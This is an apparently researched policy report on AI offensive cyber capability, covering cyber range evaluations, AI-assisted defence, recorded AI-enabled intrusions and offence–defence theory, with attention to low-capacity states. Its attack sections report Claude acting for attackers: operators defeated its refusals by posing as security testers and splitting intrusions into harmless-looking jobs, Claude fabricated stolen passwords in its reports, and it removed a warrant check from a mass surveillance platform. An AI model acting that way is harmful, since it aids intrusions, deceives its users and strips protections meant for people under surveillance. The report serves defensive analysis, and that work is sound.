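| Kimi K3 | Yes | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest closed models, July 2026 | No | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a range that involves industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure showed little about whether AI can attack a power station or waterworks.

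Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, matters most for states outside the restricted-access programmes because Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. CAISI and AISI tested it in July, before its planned release. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash in a useful way. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 could already attack a weakly defended network from inside, but was much worse at turning a flaw in well-tested software into a working exploit. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

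CAISI called the assessment preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall ability is based on ExploitBench alone. AISI compared two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, more fully and found them roughly level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Kimi K3 fits the newer pattern, since it averaged 17 steps in July, one more than Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

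This lag sets the adaptation period, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a controlled model and its wide availability. If open-weight models kept to the same lag after Mythos Preview, they would have matched its April results between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether they will make a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Price will not be an obstacle, since AISI estimates that a full run on the range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

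AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. It is hard to measure by how much, because the test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

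### Zero Energy and the models of autumn 2026

The Last Ones range was becoming too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It also has a planted attack route, so finishing it shows only that a model can find weaknesses someone put there. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route and simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research.

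*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range's design. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and NCSC helped to review its security. The range splits accounts and permissions into three separate systems for office work, network management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. The model starts on a machine with a network connection but no login details. Its goal is to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account for the research systems.

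AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. This makes it very probable that the model's true success rate in that set-up is above 70%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

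The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices.

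Some conditions in the Zero Energy test made the models' task easier. A router configuration mistake let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines on its edge. AISI treats the result as a test of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The testers also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

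Other limits of the tests may understate what the models can do. The models had no internet access, and no human steered them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", since bigger budgets and better tools could improve them. So far AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the test can't yet be used to compare them with Anthropic's models or any open-weight model.

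Two models got through Zero Energy even though it followed many standard practices. This weakens Woodward and Rogoyski's claim, made earlier in 2026, that AI makes it easier to exploit existing gaps but does not yet create access where basic security is sound. It is still unknown whether the models could have got in from outside, and AISI plans to test that separately in the next version. NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for all of them.

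### Which networks the ranges resemble

A large bank has analysts watching for alerts at all hours, but none of the ranges did. The Last Ones also has no defensive software, and a model is not penalised there for setting off alarms. Zero Energy's protective software could block some actions automatically, but nobody followed up. The ranges are therefore a poor stand-in for the bank, where an intruder that sets off alarms might lose its access within minutes.

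In August 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described how its own staff had attacked two American organisations with their consent. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at a water operator caught the first malicious file and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At a government services body, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. CISA's team had got in there through an application that still used its default passwords, and later read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

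Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the water operator stopped the attempts from going further, but IntelFusions reports that the attackers took over the Windows network at both organisations. Either way, the government body had security staff and alerts, and they made no practical difference to the attackers. If that can happen in the United States, it is probably common where one or two people look after a ministry's network during office hours. The NCSC observes that AI attacks are noisy, but that helps such a ministry little if nobody is monitoring the network when an attack happens.

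Zero Energy is only partly like a government network, because it has no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that builds up in government offices. Old equipment gives an attacker more ways in, but also makes the network bigger and messier to search. A ministry whose email and documents are hosted by a large foreign cloud company may be better protected than the range, because the company's staff watch for intruders, while a ministry that runs its own unpatched server is probably less protected.

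Automated defence might make up for some missing staff. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes a test in which software closed ports and changed rules while AI agents attacked, and reports attacker success of 0% to 55%, depending on the configuration. Alias Robotics sells security products and built the defender itself, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The wide range also suggests that the result depends heavily on the network. On the attacking side, RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at certain kinds of penetration testing (authorised attacks) on live enterprise networks.

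Even so, a range result doesn't give the probability that attackers will break into a particular country's tax office next year. That depends on whether anyone wants to attack it, how they first get access, and whether they can get a capable model to cooperate. The ranges also don't test what happens after a model reaches its goal. In Zero Energy, the goal was to obtain one password hash, so the test did not cover staying hidden, stealing large amounts of data or shutting down a service. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and a criminal steering the agent may do better than the agent alone.

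These tests also don't cover fraud by persuasion. A model that can't finish The Last Ones may still write an excellent phishing message or convincingly imitate a bank official. For a state whose citizens lose money mainly to scams, a jump in range results is little help in predicting next month's losses, and a weak result is no reason to relax.

Officials judging someone else's test should also check the token budget, since scores from runs of 2.5 million and 100 million tokens are different measurements, even for the same model. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the testing institutes' agreed guidance on this point. Among the accompanying papers, the French institute's is the most useful to a small team. It advises evaluators with little time or staff to settle which decision a result will inform, then start with light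 tests and go deeper only if those find something. For example, a ministry deciding whether to hire a night shift needs to know whether models can cross an unwatched network. It already has a good answer, so it doesn't need its own cyber range.

### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Defenders can use the same abilities. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with NCSC, names three uses: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. Most public tests cover strengthening systems, because researchers can count the flaws a program finds in code much more easily than they can judge an investigation.

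The largest of these tests was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers inserted artificial flaws into real C and Java programs, so they knew which flaws the systems should find. DARPA announced the results of the final in August 2025. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the inserted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 a task.

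That design makes the result stronger evidence than a list of discoveries would be. The models behind the systems are now old, so a new contest would probably produce higher numbers. Finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, so in principle any national CERT can use them. A CERT would still need people who can install such a system, pay for the computing, and check that a patch does not break the program it repairs.

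Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches software for unknown flaws. In 2024 it found one in SQLite, a small database program built into a vast number of phones and applications, before the faulty code was officially released. In July 2025 Google said the agent had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers knew about and were about to use. These are real successes, but Google chose the targets itself and did not publish how many flaws Big Sleep missed. Anthropic's restricted-access programme, Project Glasswing, has led to similar discoveries.

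A low-capacity state benefits from this work without doing anything itself, as long as its systems receive updates. When Google reports a flaw in SQLite and SQLite's developers fix it, a phone in Lilongwe gets the fix the same way as a phone in London. Software that no longer receives updates, such as the older versions of PHP, doesn't benefit. Neither does software that only one country uses, such as a payroll system that a contractor wrote for the civil service, because no foreign team is looking at that code.

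*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes how the centre that coordinates cyber defence across departments tested frontier models at scanning the government's own software. Intertek (2026) describes what is probably the same exercise, in which teams spent a month scanning code from nine government organisations. The teams looked only for flaws to fix and launched no simulated attacks. Britain has a large security agency and an institute of AI specialists, so a smaller state might not get the same results from the same models.

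AISI had several frontier models assess a copy of its own cloud systems, and every one found problems worth fixing. It concluded that an assessment with any recent language model would probably be useful to defenders. A ministry that can't get the strongest cyber model could therefore still do much of this work with a weaker one, particularly if nobody has ever checked its systems properly.

### Whether AI helps beginners more than experts

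Small national teams often consist of people who are still learning. If AI raised their work close to the level of experienced analysts, that would do more than any other use of AI to relieve the shortage that ITU and INTERPOL describe.

The most direct evidence comes from two randomised trials that Microsoft's economists ran in late 2023 and early 2024. They tested Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for security staff, on simulated incidents. Participants with and without the assistant did tasks such as explaining a suspicious script and writing an incident report. Novices with the assistant were 44% more accurate and 26% faster than novices without it. Experienced analysts with the assistant were 22% faster but only 7% more accurate than those without it.

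Speed improved by about the same amount for novices and experts, but accuracy improved far more among novices, as one would expect if experts already knew most of the answers. The percentages are relative. If novices had been right 40% of the time without help, a 44% improvement would raise that to about 58%, and they would still make many mistakes. Microsoft also sells the product and chose the tasks. Language models are good at reading scripts and writing summaries, but deciding at night whether to disconnect a hospital's network is a different kind of work. Novices are also less likely to notice when the assistant is wrong.

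None of the tests described here set out to reproduce conditions in a low-capacity state. British and American institutions ran almost all of them, on simulated company networks, widely used software or their own governments' systems. Language matters little when a model looks for a flaw in C code, but it may matter a good deal when an analyst has to judge a scam message in Amharic or explain an incident to a minister in Portuguese.

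In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, Gorsky (2026) argues that imported defensive tools perform poorly in Africa because their makers trained them on data and languages from other markets. This is plausible, especially for tools that check identities or spot fraud, but Gorsky gives no measurements. A national CERT could collect measurements fairly cheaply by testing its trainees on a set of its own past incidents. Half of the trainees would use an AI assistant, and an experienced analyst from another country would mark the answers without knowing who had used it.

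Gorsky also argues that AI tools need skilled people to deploy, tune and supervise them, so they are hardest to use where they would help most. In 2023, the latest year with national figures, ISC2 counted 8,352 security professionals in Nigeria and 482,985 in the United States. The Microsoft trials are consistent with this argument, because their novices used a working product with the incident data already in front of them. Other people had installed it, connected it to the network and decided what it should watch.

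## What recorded attacks show

Recorded attacks show what people have done with AI to networks that ministries, banks and companies depend on, while cyber ranges test what a model can do to a network that researchers built. Most of the detailed records come from AI developers, who can see what users ask their models to do, and from security firms that investigate break-ins.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

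In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

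The operators built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to several copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to attack anyone, so the operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. The attacks relied mostly on open-source programs that professional security testers also use.

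Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning to attacking, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several per second. That pace is good evidence that nobody was directing each step. But Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so the AI's true share would be lower if the group did planning or analysis elsewhere.

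Claude also invented results. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle has probably shrunk since then, because GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's Zero Energy range in every run without human help. Only a handful of the 30 attempts succeeded, but a low success rate matters less to an attacker when each attempt takes a person only minutes.

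### Five African cases in Anthropic's 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them concern Kenya, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Mali. Four of the five were attempts to influence opinion, and in Mali the government's own intelligence service was the customer. None was a break-in at a government network.

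| Country | Who ran the operation | What they used Claude for | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | One person, probably local | Polishing batches of 50 posts that praised a minister and attacked the opposition | Nobody outside its own circle of accounts |
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, working for Russian state interests | Radio scripts, staff contracts that required political loyalty, forged government documents | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station |
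| DR Congo | A French advertising agency, for unknown clients | 318 articles on the country, part of a network of about 70 fake news sites | Few signs of real readers |
| Sudan | One operator, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for the UN Human Rights Council in the name of a real Sudanese group, and files on UN investigators | Several social media platforms; effect on the UN unknown |
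| Mali | A consultant, probably based in Bamako, working with the state intelligence service | Designing software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | In use |

Of the four influence operations, the one in the Central African Republic had the widest reach because its operator already had a radio station. AI made the material cheap to produce but did not give it an audience. Tips from outsiders helped to uncover two of the four. Anthropic heard about the radio operation from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks Russian activity in Africa, and about the Kenyan one from OpenAI. A national CERT could have done little about any of them, since the operators did not need to break into anyone's computer. Journalists, election authorities and social media companies are better placed to respond.

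In Mali, a consultant used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build Lakana 360, a platform that collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of the country's mobile operators. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part of the system that writes a file on any phone number. Anthropic's ban ended the design work but did not shut down the platform, which runs on computers in Mali with its own AI model. A better-equipped national security agency could make things worse for a Malian journalist.

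The case also shows how much software one person with an AI subscription can now build for a state with few engineers. A ministry could build defensive software the same way, such as a system for collecting and searching its own network records, although someone would have to maintain it.

Second-hand accounts of these cases may be misleading. *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), from the Pretoria think tank Institute for Security Studies, discusses influence operations, surveillance and network intrusions together as reasons for African leaders to be vigilant. It describes a web of fake radio stations in the Central African Republic, whereas Anthropic described one real station, and it attaches a quotation about the Kenyan posts to the Congolese case. It also repeats INTERPOL's 55% as a share of all reported cybercrimes in Africa. An official who relied on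 this article could easily spend a network security budget on a propaganda problem.

### Break-ins at government agencies

Anthropic's September report includes two intrusions into governments outside the rich West, although it names neither country. One was at a government technology authority in North Africa. The attackers' methods and targets fit those of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state espionage group. They stole login details for the device that handled staff's remote connections, then used them to take over the server that managed the authority's accounts. They copied its login database, more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies.

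The group aimed most of its work at Ukraine's government and army and at makers of military drones, and Anthropic lists the break-in at the North African authority as an exception. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the labour each attack needs and so makes marginal targets worth attacking. If that is right, a state can't count on being too unimportant to attract a major power's hackers.

The other intrusion was at a government agency in Southeast Asia, where the attackers obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses. The attackers were Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. Two were undergraduates. Anthropic found that they worked by hand only on victims inside China, which suggests that their AI agents collected the Southeast Asian records with little supervision. The agency's country may not have been a low-capacity state,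 since the region includes Singapore.

The break-ins in Mexico are much better documented. According to the Israeli start-up Gambit Security, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against Mexican government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the attacker told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, find weak points in government networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft. The attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, civil registry files, government employees' login details and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so those records can't each belong to a different living taxpayer.

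The attackers used 20 flaws that Claude had identified to breach bodies including Mexico's federal tax authority, its civil registry and Monterrey's water utility, according to SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation*. The security firm SOCRadar reports that they took purchasing records and suppliers' bids from the water utility. This suggests that they reached its office systems and not its pumps. The stolen data also included sensitive details about victims of domestic violence, who could be in danger if the data circulates.

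Accounts of the Mexican case differ on basic facts. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* and VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* both report nine agencies, but the first describes a small group of attackers and the second a single attacker. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency response team, reports at least ten, including a financial institution. Some of these differences are probably because Gambit first published in February and released its full technical report only on 10 April, to give the victims time to respond.

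All these accounts go back to Gambit, which based its findings on forensic material it had recovered. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, gives an AI-generated summary of the same story. The number of accounts therefore adds little confidence in the details.

The attack in Mexico reached about nine government bodies and was nearly over when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Even that model never finished AISI's range, a simulated company network. Either the agencies' networks were easier to enter than the range, or a person working with a model achieves more than the model alone. Probably both are true, in which case a model's weak range result should not reassure a ministry much.

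### What AI changed in these attacks

The attacks in Anthropic's September report mostly began with stolen logins, unpatched devices, exposed services or phishing. None depended on a kind of attack that was new to defenders. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, only with the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that it sells more widely.

The main change was how much one person could do. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe and broke into at least 14. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen access token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A national CERT that works only office hours could miss an entire attack like this overnight.

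The kinds of attack were familiar, but some of the flaws were new. The activist broke into at least four websites through a WordPress flaw that nobody had documented. One of the Changsha group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month.

Several of the attackers' methods matter especially to states that depend on bought-in technology:

- The Russian group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuild the malware until they did not. A ministry whose main defence is antivirus software is therefore less protected than it may believe.
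- One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers. A government that rents its payroll or case-management system could lose records this way without any intruder entering its own network, and the supplier might be the only one able to notice.
- The activist planted malicious code in a victim's backups, so restoring them would have let the attacker back in. Staff have to check that a backup is clean as well as complete.

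### The warnings of autumn 2026

In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted a sharp increase in attacks. Its head, Richard Horne, blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that AI could now find on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Software makers were already fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

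Three weeks later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had shown "a marked rise" since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that organisations in several sectors had been affected. The two statements are compatible, because incident reports may have taken weeks to arrive, or attackers may have been using AI for work they already did without attacking much more often. Martin's article gives no number of attacks for any month, so the size of the rise is unknown.

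The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, ready-made software that directs AI agents through a break-in. Security professionals wrote these frameworks for authorised testing. The most prominent in November was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost to the use of these frameworks with either cheap open models or access that resellers had obtained illegally.

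The FBI has also warned of such attacks on government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure worldwide, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reported that the bureau had published 102 internet addresses linked to Artex, along with other traces it leaves. The FBI recommends containing attacks automatically and having a person approve payments.

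Pakistan's national CERT issued its own warning on 5 November. According to The Express Tribune's *AI tools increase cyberattack risks* (2026), the team told banks to expect automated login attempts, disrupted services and tampering with the balances customers see. It told utilities to watch for unexplained changes to pressure, temperature or power settings. The advice was sound and mostly conventional: multi-factor authentication, less equipment exposed to the internet, separate networks for offices and industrial machinery, and manual or backup procedures for essential services.

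The article mentions no attack in Pakistan. The team's example was a series of attacks on supermarket refrigerators in Europe, and it said nobody had confirmed that AI played a role in them. Its warning is therefore a forecast, not evidence that AI-enabled attacks on Pakistani banks have increased. Like ThaiCERT in its notice about Mexico, the team drew on events abroad, which is a reasonable way to prepare when a team has few cases of its own.

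The NCSC, however, judged that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. According to Martin, the agency said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave attackers only what a typical criminal could already get. The agents were still noisy, although future frameworks might be stealthier. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals.

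This conclusion is credible, partly because Anthropic reached much the same one from different evidence. It is less comforting for a low-capacity state than for Britain, because such states lack the staff for good practice. That means knowing what systems one has, updating them quickly, removing old accounts and reading the alerts. An unprotected system that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, so putting these jobs off has become more dangerous.

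The standard for defenders is also rising. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's models got through Zero Energy, the NCSC spoke on 1 December of "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Few small ministries can patch that quickly. Taking a forgotten server offline is much more feasible, since it requires a list of systems and someone with the authority to act, but no overnight staff.

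### Attacks that nobody records

The known cases are a small and biased sample. An AI developer sees only what people do with its own models. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 leaves out attackers who avoided detection, who may well be more careful. The cases in the September report are even more selective because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new, so they show what is possible but not how common it is.

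Some attackers are hard for a developer to detect even on its own service. The French-speaking activist worked for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Developers also cannot monitor someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine. The NCSC names cheap open models as a cause of the autumn rise, so developers' records probably cover a shrinking share of AI-enabled attacks.

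Security firms mostly see attacks on their own customers, as with the African ransomware figures, and few small ministries can afford their services. The firms also gain from publicising dramatic cases. News coverage doesn't correct for either problem. For example, Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) both attribute what they report to Anthropic.

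A state that can't detect intrusions will report few of them. Suppose one country suffers 40 intrusions in a year, detects half and discloses three-quarters of those, so it reports 15. Another suffers 100, detects a tenth and discloses a fifth of those, so it reports two and looks much safer. CISA's test attack on an American government body showed that even an organisation with security staff can completely miss an intrusion.

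Data theft is particularly easy to miss because a copied identity database keeps working as before. By contrast, the ransomware that disrupted Costa Rica's ministries in 2022 was obvious because systems stopped working. Foreign companies made the thefts in Mexico, North Africa and Southeast Asia public. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate, but it did not name the North African or Southeast Asian country, so people whose records were stolen there can't learn of the theft from its report.

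Disclosure is slow and partial in rich countries too. Canada confirmed a breach of its military export permit system amid suspected AI-assisted attacks on federal networks, but had not established whether any data was exposed, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Canada's Military Export Permit System in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack* (2026). The confirmation at least lets outsiders know that an intrusion occurred.

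Lists like the FBI's give a low-capacity state a cheap way to look for attacks it has missed. A national CERT can search stored network records for the 102 addresses and investigate any machine that exchanged data with one of them. A match is only a lead, since attackers rent and abandon addresses and an innocent user may have held one earlier. Finding no match is even weaker evidence that there was no attack, especially as attackers can now replace their tools quickly. The search also works only if someone kept the records, and in many governments the foreign provider that runs the network holds them. Requiring the provider in its next contract to keep them for a year and hand them over on request would cost little compared with a monitoring centre.

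## Models of who gains from AI, attackers or defenders

The record of attacks is too patchy to settle whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, so researchers also compare the resources each side needs and how fast it can act. They call this question the offence–defence balance, a term from military strategy for the resources one side needs to beat the other. Scholars tend to think attackers have the advantage in cyberspace but have reached no consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by experts from many countries, does not conclude which side AI will favour.

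### Skill, cost and what each side wants

In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) argues that it is too general to say attackers have the advantage because they need one way in while defenders have to guard them all. Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, compares the attacker's gain from an operation, minus its cost, with the defender's gain minus cost. The costs depend on how complicated each side's goal is and how well each organisation manages complicated technology.

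Defence is usually more complicated than attack, because a large system has more flaws than its owner can find before an attacker finds one. Good management makes up some of the difference, because the owner can see the whole system, scan it continually and update it on a schedule, while an outsider sees only the parts that face the internet.

Slayton's test case was Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (Slayton, 2017) estimates that it cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran tens of millions. The attack set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months. The attackers spent much of their money learning how the centrifuges worked, which engineers knew but had not stored on any computer. Cost probably wasn't the deciding factor for either side, since both seemed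 to value the programme at around $10 billion a year.

Slayton argues that a balance exists only between a particular attacker and a particular defender, over a particular goal. A ministry may be reasonably safe from criminals who want a quick ransom but almost defenceless against an intelligence service that wants its diplomatic messages. The question of whether AI favours attackers against, say, Zambia is therefore too broad to answer.

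Skilled labour accounts for most of the cost of both attack and defence, so AI that does skilled work should make both cheaper. But attackers can put it to use more easily. An attacker needs a model and a target, while a ministry needs a list of its machines, permission to change them, and an official willing to take the blame if an update stops the payroll. Low-capacity states are short of this kind of organisation, so Slayton's theory is less reassuring for them than for a well-run agency.

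Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier and that war games and cyber ranges could supply real odds of success. Slayton replied that the organisers of one US exercise did not even count intrusion attempts, because counting would have distracted the players. That reply is weaker now, because when the attacker is a program, testers can count every attempt and its cost, as AISI does. But AISI's ranges have no human defenders, so they measure only the attacker's side of Slayton's comparison between offence and defence.

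### Organisations on the trailing edge

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argued that most organisations barely take part in the contest between attackers and defenders. They start from a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which both sides increase their spending together. When spending is low, an increase helps the attacker, because the defender has probably not found the flaw that the attacker finds. When spending is high, an increase helps the defender, because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and a defender that spends heavily can find nearly all of them.

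Google can afford to reach the high end. Murphy and Stone call organisations that can't or won't do so "trailing-edge". These organisations run old software, leave security jobs unfilled and install patches late. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, about 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

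These organisations mostly escaped attack because there were far more weak targets than skilled criminals. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by running attacks with little supervision and letting unskilled people start them. They also expect it to erase the habits and reused tools that help investigators trace attackers, which would make attackers less afraid of arrest.

Their main example of a trailing-edge organisation is Equifax, a large and profitable credit agency. In March 2017 it learned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, software it used for its websites. Staff patched the flaw within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stayed until the end of July, taking records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax handled patches and had recommended an accurate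 inventory of its machines, but Equifax had not finished that work.

Murphy and Stone accept that AI also helps defenders write fixes, review code, list their machines and spot unusual traffic. But software makers already produced most fixes reasonably quickly. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, said that makers had met its deadline for fixing 96.9% of the flaws it reported. An automatic inventory would have helped Equifax more than faster fixes, but every organisation's network is different, so somebody has to adapt the tool to each one and keep paying for it.

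The argument explains a lot with few assumptions, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026 is what we would expect from it. Its evidence on defenders is thinner, mainly business surveys and a few American disasters.

### From firms to states

Woodward and Rogoyski extend the argument to countries. They consider a state to be on the trailing edge if its attackers have frontier models but its defenders lack them because of price, infrastructure or another government's export decision.

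Much of the comparison holds, because ministries also run old software and leave posts empty. Murphy and Stone warn that after a wave of attacks everyone will try to hire from the same small pool of specialists, and a government that pays civil-service salaries would do badly in that competition.

Firms and low-capacity states fall behind for different reasons. Murphy and Stone's firms could often have spent more but gambled that nobody would attack them. Murphy and Stone propose making that gamble less attractive by letting customers sue after a breach and by subsidising security audits. A low-capacity state may want to do better but be unable to. Its courts may take years to decide a lawsuit, and it may have no auditors to subsidise.

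Attackers also treat states differently. A criminal compares the cost of a break-in with the proceeds, but a spy may want a foreign ministry's files whatever they would sell for, so some poor governments were worth attacking long before AI. The loss of deterrence probably matters less to these governments too, because a country whose police could seldom trace a foreign hacker had little deterrence to lose.

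Unlike a company, a government can order every ministry to take old websites down, buy services for all of them under one contract, and set conditions for the foreign firms that run its networks. It also consists of many organisations, and its central bank may be well ahead of its district hospitals. The trailing-edge argument therefore applies better to individual public bodies than to a state as a whole.

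Woodward and Rogoyski's emphasis on access to frontier models is the weakest part of the extension. The British firms in Murphy and Stone's survey figures could buy almost any security product on the market and still patched late. A ministry given the best model would still need staff to act on the results. Woodward and Rogoyski nearly agree, writing that a poor state almost certainly gets more protection from basic security than from training a model.

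### Fast and slow patching: a worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how faster exploits affect a slow-moving organisation. Suppose two governments each have 1,000 servers with the same flaw, and that their median patching times are 7 days and 60 days. Suppose also that the share of servers still unpatched after t days is 2^(−t/m), where m is the median patching time, so the number of unpatched servers halves every m days.

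| When attackers have a working exploit | Open servers, quick government (m = 7) | Open servers, slow government (m = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch comes out | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 1 | 906 | 989 |
| Day 30 | 51 | 707 |
| Day 59 | 3 | 506 |

The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. By then, the quick government in the example would have had three servers still vulnerable.

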